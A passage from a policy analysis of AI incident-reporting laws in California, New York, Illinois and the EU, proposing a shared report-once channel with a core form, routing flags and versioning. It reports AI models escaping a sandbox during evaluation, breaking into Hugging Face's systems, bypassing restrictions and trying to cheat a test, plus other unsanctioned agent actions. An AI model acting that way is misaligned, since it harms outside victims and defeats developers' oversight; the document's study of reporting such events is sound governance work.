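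| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same four items | First three items required; the form also asks for the fourth | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, the response and more |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Interim reports at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
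| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act only requires a report "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the Code, which developers sign voluntarily. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

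The states' penalties for not reporting apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer that doesn't report an incident breaks the law without risking one of these fines. Even a large company faces modest penalties in the states compared with the EU. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for its first failure to report in New York. If its lawyers are short of time, they may prioritize the EU filing, although New York's is usually due sooner.

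Illinois's incident reporting duty appears to start on 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect according to BillTrack50, because the statute's section on incidents sets no later date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting in a sentence that opens with "beginning January 1, 2028", but the statute applies that date to other duties, such as publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor.

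### When the time starts to run

Suppose engineers notice on a Monday morning that one of their models has probably injured someone, and the company's safety committee confirms it on Friday morning. In Illinois, the report is due on Thursday, because the 72 hours run from Monday, when the engineers already had grounds for a reasonable belief. New York's law gives two starting points joined by "or" and does not specify which prevails, so a developer could argue that it has until the following Monday. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but the reporting section does not specify how sure a developer must be for an incident to count as discovered.

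Gluck notes that the RAISE Act lets the regulator make rules, so New York can probably settle its own ambiguity. Until it does, a developer that wants to be safe should count the deadline from the first reasonable belief in every jurisdiction. A shared channel would need the same starting point, because it is the earliest of the three and satisfies the other two.

The EU's reporting period can start long after the harm. A developer may hear about a damaged power station in the news and learn a month later that its model was involved, and the two-day period starts only when it learns this. But developers can't wait for proof, because the Code also requires them to report if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model caused the harm.

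No jurisdiction has the shortest deadline for every type of harm. New York and Illinois require a death to be reported a week sooner than the EU does, but the EU allows only two days for the worst infrastructure failures. A developer therefore cannot follow one law's deadlines in every case. It has to classify the harm first, when it may still know little about it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an authority appropriate to the incident within 24 hours, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer does not have to tell the states' own AI reporting offices in that time. One call to the FBI might therefore meet the 24-hour duty in all three states. If so, American law already contains a small report-once rule, though nobody seems to have described it as one. The developer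 would presumably still owe the ordinary reports afterwards, since the urgent call does not clearly replace them under any of the three laws.

### Which New York office receives reports

Descriptions of the RAISE Act name different recipients because New York replaced the original text. PYMNTS describes the first version, under which developers submit safety protocols to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and the attorney general. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that version and replaces it with a new article.

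Under the new text, incident reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report, but does not receive the reports directly. DIGIT must consider passing them on.

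DIGIT got its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. It opened a portal on 10 November where large developers must register by 1 January. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit and was still hiring for it. California has had more time, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already links to a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents.

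### Where the duties overlap

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, so an event that qualifies in one will normally qualify in the others. The main exception is geographical, because according to Gluck, New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while California's has no such limit. If a model that exists only on servers in San Francisco injures an engineer there, its developer might have to report the incident to California but not to New York.

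The EU's list of harms is quite different. The next table applies both definitions to some possible events, assuming the models are available in all four places.

| Event | The three states | EU | Offices that must receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer loses control of a model and someone dies | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Developer loses control of a model and someone suffers a minor injury | Yes | Probably not | 4 |
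| Model deceives its developer in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | Yes | Probably not | 4 |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes | 1 |
| Model irreversibly damages a power grid, with no injuries and losses below $1 billion | No | Yes | 1 |

Only the death must be reported in both the EU and the American states. The minor injury is reportable in the states but not the EU, because the states' loss-of-control category requires only "bodily injury", while the EU rule requires serious harm to health. The power grid case is reportable only in the EU, because American law doesn't require reports of damage of $1 billion or less unless someone is hurt or the model also deceived its developer.

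Most of the duplication is therefore among the four American offices. If they accepted a single shared report, a developer that now has to file five reports after a death would file two. Including the EU would reduce that to one. In the theft and power grid cases, linking Brussels with the states would not reduce the number of reports the developer files, and only the American offices would gain. Legislators will probably find less paperwork a persuasive reason to create a channel among the states, and better information a more persuasive reason to include the EU.

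The American and European rules also share some gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither regime requires developers to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to be reportable. If a model caused 40 minor system failures in a month, for example, the developer might not owe anyone a report, and a reporting channel would then have nothing to forward.

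### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Both companies went public voluntarily, so the case is a good test of what the laws would have required if the companies had stayed silent. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect, but they would have required the same as California's.

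Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that state law arguably did not require a report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer, and it applies only if three conditions are all met:

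- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring.** The OpenAI models did bypass restrictions and try to cheat on the company's test. But they may simply have used every means available to them, and public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide it.
- **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The models were in an evaluation, but it was meant to measure their hacking ability in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company. They consider this condition arguably satisfied.
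- **The manner of the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and the event was a long way from mass casualties.

They also object that a developer often cannot tell, without investigating first, whether a model was deceptive or what its behaviour implies about future risk. The law makes the duty to report under this category depend on those answers, although reports are meant to help authorities find them.

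KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is more definite that there was no duty to report, but for a different reason. It says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. If a model killed someone during a safety test, the developer would still have to report it.

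One can also argue that OpenAI did have a duty. Its models carried out a cyberattack on their own and evaded its control, and both appear in the legal definition of catastrophic risk. A regulator could say that such an event is evidence that the risk is higher than anyone had assumed. But the harm at risk must also be catastrophic, and a single break-in with limited losses is weak evidence of that. Arnold and Llerena's doubts seem justified, although the question is close enough that a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to file anyway.

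The EU's Code of Practice fits the case better, because it counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code and knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were involved, so a report to the AI Office would have been due by 26 July. However, the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and at least one of the models was still unreleased.

Hugging Face, the victim, may have had a clearer duty to disclose than OpenAI, the developer. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. In July it was still unclear whether the models had taken any customer or partner data. If they had, Hugging Face could have had to disclose the theft even if OpenAI didn't have to report anything to the state.

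### What OpenAI and officials have said since

OpenAI has not publicly said that it filed a report under SB 53. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. KQED does not name the authorities. Cal OES could not easily confirm whether OpenAI filed a report, because state law exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

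State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished. By September he was calling it a mistake that the law had not covered the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it too asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

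California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers to subpoena OpenAI after a series of incidents with its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. A state that can issue subpoenas does not strictly need a reporting law to investigate an incident it has heard about. In this case, California heard because two companies chose to publish. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the others' silence does not prove they have had none.

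Two days after the lawsuit, the state published recommended changes to its AI safety laws, including wider incident reporting, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The agency that wrote the recommendations consulted Cal OES, which would have to handle the additional reports.

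### Reporting rules in other countries

Outside the United States and the EU, a developer has few incident reports to file. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. The survey covers risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting. As of 30 July 2026, eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in each area, so at least that many had some rule, guidance or proposal on incident reporting. Many of these have no legal force, since only 22 percent of all the provisions surveyed are in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.

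Existing reporting duties fall on companies that deploy or buy AI systems, online platforms, and firms that already answer to a sector regulator, but usually not on the company that trained the model. Most of these duties use channels that governments built for other purposes, so deadlines tend to follow the older rules and can differ as widely as the EU's deadlines for cyber incidents and data breaches.

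A reporting channel for developers would not remove this duplication, because their customers may have to report the same incident separately. If a frontier model corrupts a bank's payment records in a country that requires banks to report technical failures, the bank must report to its financial supervisor, and the developer may report the same event to the European AI Office. Two authorities then have partial accounts of one incident and may not know it. They could match the reports more easily if the developer gave its customers the incident number from its own report and the customers quoted it in theirs.

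*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. It found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found evident gaps in exchanging risk information across borders. A country with no system could adopt an existing form and join a channel more easily than one that had to change a system it had spent years building, so there is some advantage in designing the channel before the countries without systems legislate.

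### How much duplication there is

Nobody has published how many incident reports any of these offices has received. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028, and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. New York has also not said which companies have registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

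There is probably almost no duplicate incident reporting today. Only California and the EU have duties in effect, and the two overlap mainly when an incident kills or seriously injures someone or does enormous damage. The best-known incident so far may not have required a report in California. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI of every kind, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. Very few of those are likely to meet California's definition.

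From January developers will have more offices to notify, but fatal incidents should be rare and the American reports are short. In an ordinary year, large developers will probably spend more time on the summaries that California, New York and Illinois require of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are normally due every three months, so a developer that carries out such assessments could owe the three states 12 a year on the same subject, even without an incident. A channel that also carried these summaries would be used regularly, so the offices could find faults in it before an emergency.

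The number of incident reports could rise quickly if legislators widen the definitions. In ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. If developers had 24 such events a year in total and had to report each one to all five offices, they would file 120 initial reports instead of 24. Arnold and Llerena want a wider definition but would allow slower, periodic reporting for most events, which would limit the burden.

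Widening the definitions could also make the states' rules less alike. California would have to amend its statute, while New York may be able to change some details by regulation, and the two are unlikely to act at the same time or in the same words. Developers would then have to analyse each incident separately under each state's law, which they largely avoid now because the definitions match. States that want a common channel should agree on a new definition before any of them adopts one. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) already proposes that states exchange reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

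The annual summaries will not show how many reports are duplicates, because the states must anonymise and aggregate the information. If California, New York and Illinois each report two incidents for 2027, readers will not know whether there were two incidents or six. Each office could fix this by asking developers where else they have reported an incident and publishing how many of its reports other offices also received.

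## Writing one incident report that serves several laws

The bank's record of the American saver in Leeds has fixed fields and covers a year that has ended, so its figures change only to correct a mistake. Software can sort the record by country and, if the taxpayer number is genuine, match it to a tax return.

An AI developer has to write much of an incident report in prose, often before it understands what happened. Suppose a model running machines in a warehouse ignores a shutdown command, and a worker sprains a wrist. On the first day, the developer may know when the accident happened but not whether the model caused it. A week later, its engineers may find that they named the wrong version of the model. The report still needs a written description, but fixed fields can record who is reporting, when the developer found out and how sure it is, which is most of what an office needs to forward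 a report, update it or match it with another.

### Formats that already exist

The OECD designed its common framework to cover every kind of AI incident. OECD staff collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The OECD wanted anyone to be able to report, which probably explains why the date, the system's name, and the developer's name are optional. A developer that filled in only the mandatory fields would omit the date, which all three American states require.

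When the OECD published its framework in March 2025, it still planned to test the framework by letting people submit reports to its AI Incidents Monitor, which collected incidents from the news. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) has since sought to align its incident reporting with the framework "wherever possible". But that guidance covers high-risk AI systems, not the general-purpose models that frontier developers make.

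For those models the Commission published a separate template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the Code of Practice. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists nine items that a developer must report as far as it knows them:

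1. the start and end dates;
2. the harm and the victims;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. the developer's response;
7. anything the developer recommends that the authorities do;
8. the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs;
9. any connected patterns from monitoring, such as near misses.

The first seven belong in the initial report.

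The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wrote a much longer format for banks, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). It covers operational incidents such as system failures and data breaches, and defines 87 items, of which 39 are optional. A first report on an ongoing incident needs only 19 items. Six of those concern the incident itself, and the other 13 identify the sender, the recipient, a contact person and the format of the message. An intermediate report needs up to 33 items and a final report 48.

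FIRE is not binding, and the Bank for International Settlements named no authority that had adopted it in its summary of the format, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026). The best evidence of its influence comes from Britain, where regulators proposed to align their rules with it and respondents supported this, according to the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026). The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers. Under the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), a single regime for both regulators and the Bank of England applies from 18 March 2027. The law firm HFW explains in *UK* that the regime has one definition of an incident, one set of thresholds and one portal, so a firm under both regulators makes one submission that reaches both.

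The British regulators' shared incident report gives AI authorities a very good example of one report serving two regulators, although nobody has yet used it. But those regulators work in one country and agreed on a common definition, while California and the EU would have to share a form despite still disagreeing about what counts as an incident.

### One long form or a short core

The simplest shared form would contain every item that any of the four laws requires. The states' four items and the EU's nine have two in common, the date and the account of what happened, so the form would have 11 items. Every office would get the same document.

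In the warehouse case, however, the developer probably has to report only to the four American offices, because a sprained wrist is unlikely to count as serious harm in the EU. The long form would require it to provide seven items that no American law requires. One of them is a root cause analysis, which even the EU does not expect in a first report. Each new law could also lengthen the form for every developer, including those the law did not cover.

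A single report could serve several laws if it had a short core of facts that any office would need and an added part for each law. Offices want reports for different reasons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which such systems differ. California's emergency office needs to know quickly whether the model is under control, while New York's financial regulator may care more about whether the developer broke the law. Both need to know which model was involved and when the incident happened.

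The draft core below shows which laws list each field as required in a report. "Not listed" means only that the field is not in the law's list or the EU's nine items. An office may still ask for it on its own form.

| Core field | What the developer enters | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident identifier | Number from the home authority, and the version of the report | Not listed | Not listed |
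| Developer | Legal name and a contact who can answer at any hour | Not listed | Not listed |
| Model | Name and version | Not listed | Required |
| Time of incident | Start and, if it is over, end | Required | Required |
| Time of discovery | When staff first had reason to believe it had happened | Not listed | Not listed |
| Description | Short, plain account of events | Required | Required |
| Harm | Type, number of people and losses | Only as a reason why the event qualifies | Required |
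| Affected places | Where people suffered harm and where affected systems are | Not listed | Not listed |
| Containment | Whether the model is under control, and what the developer has done | Not listed | Required, as part of the response |
| Cause | Best current explanation | Not listed | Required in the final report |
| Confidence | "Confirmed", "likely", "suspected" or "not yet known" for each statement | Not listed | Not listed, but developers must record missing information as missing |

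No law lists the time of discovery among the items to report, although nearly every deadline runs from when the developer learned something. An office that receives only the date of the incident cannot tell whether the report is late.

The three states could share one added part, because their definitions are nearly the same. In it, the developer would explain why the event qualifies and say whether it was using the model internally. The European part would contain the evidence, the recommendations, the patterns from monitoring and the technical detail of the root cause.

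In the warehouse case the developer would still fill in four fields that no state requires: model, harm, containment and cause. Any plain description would probably include the first three, and the developer could mark the cause "not yet known". The core also needs no legal judgement, so engineers could complete it while lawyers worked on the added parts. A developer with a 72-hour deadline could therefore report what had happened before finishing a legal argument, which seems the strongest reason to prefer the core to the long form.

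FIRE takes a middle course by letting each authority choose from the same 87 items and make optional ones compulsory. An authority that wants to stay fully aligned should not add new items. This stops local questions from piling up, but it depends on the original drafters having foreseen what every regulator would need, which people drafting a format for AI incidents in 2026 probably can't do.

### Sending the report only where a law requires it

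Routing flags could direct incident reports to the relevant authorities, much as the tax-residence field directs CRS records. For each authority, the developer would name the category of incident and mark "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to show whether it believed that authority's legal trigger had been met. The home authority would forward the core of the report and the relevant added part to every authority marked "yes".

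FIRE already has a field of this kind. A bank can use it to record the reporting criterion it has met for each recipient, such as an estimated loss above Authority X's $1 million threshold. Some flags would need only one factual question. The law firm A&O Shearman gives the example of EU financial companies that already report technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. If an incident involves one of their AI systems, they must file an additional report under the AI Act only when it affects fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision might.

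The flags could change as facts emerge. If thieves copy a model's weights and hurt nobody, the developer marks the EU "yes" and the three states "no". If the theft leads to an injury three weeks later, the developer changes the states' flags to "yes". By the time the American offices receive their first report, the European AI Office may already have its third.

Under FIRE, the newcomer receives its own initial report, with a field that shows who received earlier ones. One report can go to several authorities only if they are all at the same stage. An AI channel could drop that condition and send the newcomer the latest version. The American offices would have little use for a three-week-old account of a theft, and they could see from the version number that earlier accounts existed.

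Developers and authorities will sometimes disagree about a flag. A developer has an obvious reason to mark "no", and the home authority may not know another government's law well enough to overrule it. The receiving authority should decide, since the law is its own, but it can't judge a report it hasn't seen.

A workable rule would let the home authority change a "no" to "uncertain", but never a "yes" to a "no". Any office marked "uncertain" would receive only the core and have a fixed time to decide whether its trigger had been met. If it decided the law did not apply, it would delete its copy, as authorities should do under FIRE with reports sent to them by mistake. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have marked California "uncertain". Cal OES would then have had the facts in July, and OpenAI's lawyers would not have had to decide alone whether the models had deceived anyone.

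Developers might resist because filing could look like an admission. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft template for a different group of companies, includes a useful statement that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. A company can also close a case with a final report explaining why the event was not reportable. In the warehouse, engineers might discover that the shutdown command never reached the model, so nobody had lost control of it. The developer could then withdraw its claim that the law applied without withdrawing the facts it had reported.

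### Versions and corrections

AI incident reports could cite the version they replace, as corrected CRS records do. Each new version should contain the whole current report and begin with a list of changes, so that an official who has read version 3 of a long description doesn't have to compare it with version 4 line by line.

That list should separate new information from corrections. If a developer reports that it has contained a model and then finds a copy running on another server, an office that has sent its emergency staff home needs to see at once that the earlier statement was wrong. The confidence labels also help, because readers should be less surprised by a change to a "suspected" cause than to a "confirmed" one.

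FIRE also records the type of incident separately from its cause. Many older forms list "phishing" as a type of incident, although phishing is a method and the incident is, say, a data breach. AI reports need the same separation, because a developer may know on the first day that its model entered another company's systems but need weeks to work out whether the model deceived its monitors. The developer could report the entry as "confirmed" and the deception as "not yet known".

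A bank using FIRE marks an incident as open, resolved or closed. It can reopen an incident that it wrongly thought it had resolved, but it reports a separate recurrence as a new incident and cites the old one. An AI developer would reopen an incident if it found a surviving copy of the escaped model. If the same failure occurred at another customer's site a month later, the developer would report a new incident and link it to the first.

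### Several reports of one event

The developer, the victim and the deployer (the company using the model) may each report the same serious incident. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents, or more than four per incident (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Most of these reports come from the media, and an official office would receive far fewer, but it would still greatly overestimate how often models fail if it counted every report as a separate incident.

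FIRE identifies an incident by the reporting bank's own reference number, which is optional. That works when one bank reports to several authorities, but a developer and its customer would each use a different number for the same event. Using the home authority's number would avoid this, provided the developer passed it on to the deployers and victims it knew of. If a report arrived without the number, software could look for other reports with a similar time, place and model, and an official would decide whether to link them.

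The software should compare when the incidents happened, not when they were reported. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days in the database's records on self-driving vehicles. Official deadlines would shorten the delay for developers, but victims may have no deadline and may not learn for months that an AI model was involved.

Sometimes the victim will report first, as Hugging Face did. In a shared system, its report might have had "not yet known" in the model field. An official could still have linked it to OpenAI's report by matching the time of the attack and the systems involved.

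Linked reports should remain separate documents. If the victim says a model was in its systems for three days and the developer says it was there for one, the disagreement may be the most useful information in the file, and a merged report would probably hide it.

The core would also have to work for people outside the developer, since California accepts reports from the public. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends that the contents of mandatory reports also inform voluntary and citizen reports. A warehouse worker could fill in the same core as the developer and mark most technical fields "not yet known".

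One report may also cover several events, because the EU lets developers group similar incidents if they report by the deadline for the earliest one. Each event in the group should have its own number, or a customer's report of the third event could be linked to the first by mistake.

### Weak definitions and overloaded first reports

A common form could weaken reporting if governments agreed to include only the fields their laws already share. Only two of the draft core's 11 fields, the time of the incident and the description, appear in all four laws. A form with just those two fields would be nearly useless for routing or matching.

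But a shared form does not require a shared definition. FIRE sets no triggers or deadlines, and the OECD lets countries make more of its fields mandatory. With routing flags, the EU could keep collecting reports of stolen weights while California collected them only after an injury. The developer would still need to examine each law, so the form would save less legal work than a common definition would. A legislature writing a new law might also copy the core and assume it was sufficient. The agreement could describe the core as a minimum, though legislators might ignore that.

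Overloading the first report is a more practical danger, because the people who know the answers are usually also trying to stop the incident. The FSB warns that excessive early reporting can distract a company from its response. After a consultation, the FSB (2025) reduced the number of items in FIRE. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that Britain's regulators had proposed separate initial, interim and final reports, but merged them into one, removed some fields and made others optional. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* describes how the FCA's rules also distinguish standard reports from enhanced ones. These changes suggest that designers tend to ask for too much at first, even when they have consulted the companies.

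An AI channel could accept a first report with only the developer's name, the time of discovery, a short description and the routing flags, plus "not yet known" wherever that was true. Developers could abuse this by leaving "not yet known" in place for months. Both FIRE and the draft European template have a field for when the sender expects to report next. An AI form could require such a date beside every unanswered field, so the home authority would know when to follow up.

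## Choosing the first recipient and making one filing count

Suppose a developer loses control of a model in spring 2027 and someone dies. The developer learns of the death on a Monday morning and reports it to Cal OES, California's emergency office, on Tuesday. On Wednesday an official in Sacramento forwards the report to New York's Department of Financial Services. The department then has the same information as California, but if the developer itself hasn't filed in New York by Thursday morning, it has probably broken New York law.

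A report-once channel needs two legal rules, and FATCA's Model 1 agreements contain both. The first office to receive a report must have authority to forward it, and the other governments must accept that filing as meeting the developer's duty to them. With only the forwarding rule, governments would share more information but developers would file as often as before. If governments accepted the first filing but the office receiving it had no authority to forward it, developers would save work but some offices might never hear of an incident.

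### What California's law allows

SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows Cal OES or the attorney general to send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Foreign governments are not on the list, so Cal OES has no clear authority to forward a report to the EU. It is also unclear whether Cal OES could send one to New York, because "state agencies" may not include those of other states.

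The same section contains California's deemed-compliance rule, which lets a developer meet the state's requirements by following a federal reporting standard that Cal OES has designated as equivalent. The federal standard must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A designated federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so a developer could report only to the federal government and Cal OES might never learn of the incident. New York avoids this problem by requiring a copy of the federal report. Because designation is optional, Cal OES could also avoid it by waiting to designate a rule until the federal recipient has promised to forward the reports it receives.

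In its comparison, Morrison Foerster found similar clauses in New York and Illinois. All three states can designate a guidance document, which may matter because a federal agency can issue guidance without waiting for Congress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could issue guidance in which it asks developers to send it the states' four items within 72 hours. If all three states designated that guidance, a developer could file once with CAISI and send New York a copy. The guidance would be voluntary under federal law, but a developer that chose to follow it and then didn't would break state law.

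This looks like the quickest route to a single American filing, but it is unclear whether the Trump administration would help. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that California's and New York's laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation, including an executive order. But the administration does make demands of developers without a new statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

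Cal OES must also revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. If California widens its definition of a critical safety incident, as the governor's office recommended in November, a federal rule based on the old definition might no longer be equivalent. Developers would then have to file separate reports with California again. The states should settle their new definition before anyone drafts federal guidance to match it.

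### How CIRCIA combines the two rules

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, combines both rules for cyberattacks. Once its implementing rule takes effect, companies in critical sectors will have to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe an incident happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them.

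The law exempts a company that must already report substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. The exemption applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a working way to share reports. Under a separate provision, federal agencies have 24 hours to pass on the cyber incident reports they receive.

Defence contractors, for example, already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense. If CISA and the department had an agreement, a contractor that discovered a break-in on Monday morning could report it to the department by Thursday morning. The department would then have until Friday morning to inform CISA, and the contractor would not have to file a separate initial report with CISA. CISA might learn of the attack a day later than it would have from the contractor.

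Poireault (2026), in *US*, cites an estimate that CIRCIA will apply to about 316,000 entities, of which 72,000 are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the defence department. An agreement with that department could spare up to 23 percent of all covered entities a second filing. AI authorities should likewise start with the pair of offices that receives the most duplicate reports.

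Nobody has used the exception yet, because the main duty is not in force. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Poireault reports that it also missed a later target of May 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. More than four and a half years after Congress acted, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

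Many comments on the draft rule asked for closer alignment with other federal reporting requirements, Mascellino notes. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single attack on a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. CIRCIA provides for a council to harmonise these requirements. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule, which is not yet published, into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

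CIRCIA does not cover AI incidents as such. If an escaped model broke into a large hospital, the hospital would probably have to report as the victim, but the developer would not have to report merely because its model did it. If thieves broke into the developer's systems and copied a model's weights, the developer might have to report to CISA, provided it counted as a critical infrastructure company. A report to Cal OES would not exempt the developer, because CIRCIA's exception covers only reports to other federal agencies. CIRCIA may therefore add a filing for some AI incidents.

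### What the EU's single entry point leaves out

The EU's proposed single entry point for incident reports would leave companies' separate reporting duties in force. It isn't law yet, because the member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on it. The Commission designed it for reports under five sets of EU rules, on cybersecurity, data protection, financial firms' technology, electronic identification and critical services, but not for reports under the AI Act. If thieves copied a model's weights and its users' personal data from a developer's servers in Dublin, the developer could use the entry point to report the data breach but would still have to report the theft of the weights to the European AI Office.

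Legislators could add AI incidents later. This would help with thefts like the one in Dublin, which fall under several European laws, but it would not affect American filings. CIRCIA's exception is a better model for an AI channel because it removes the duty to file a second report, and does so only when the offices can share reports.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Congress could create the federal standard that the states' clauses need. In early December 2026 it had three main proposals before it. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

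The biggest change to the FRONTIER Act concerns state law. The version that Representatives Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced in July would have set uniform national standards for incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and counted a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It would also have displaced the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, but Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

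The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would make incident reporting mandatory, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If that delay applied to incident reports, developers would not have to file before the middle of 2028, even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

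Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention an incident-reporting duty in the Act, but an approval system could easily make reporting a condition of approval.

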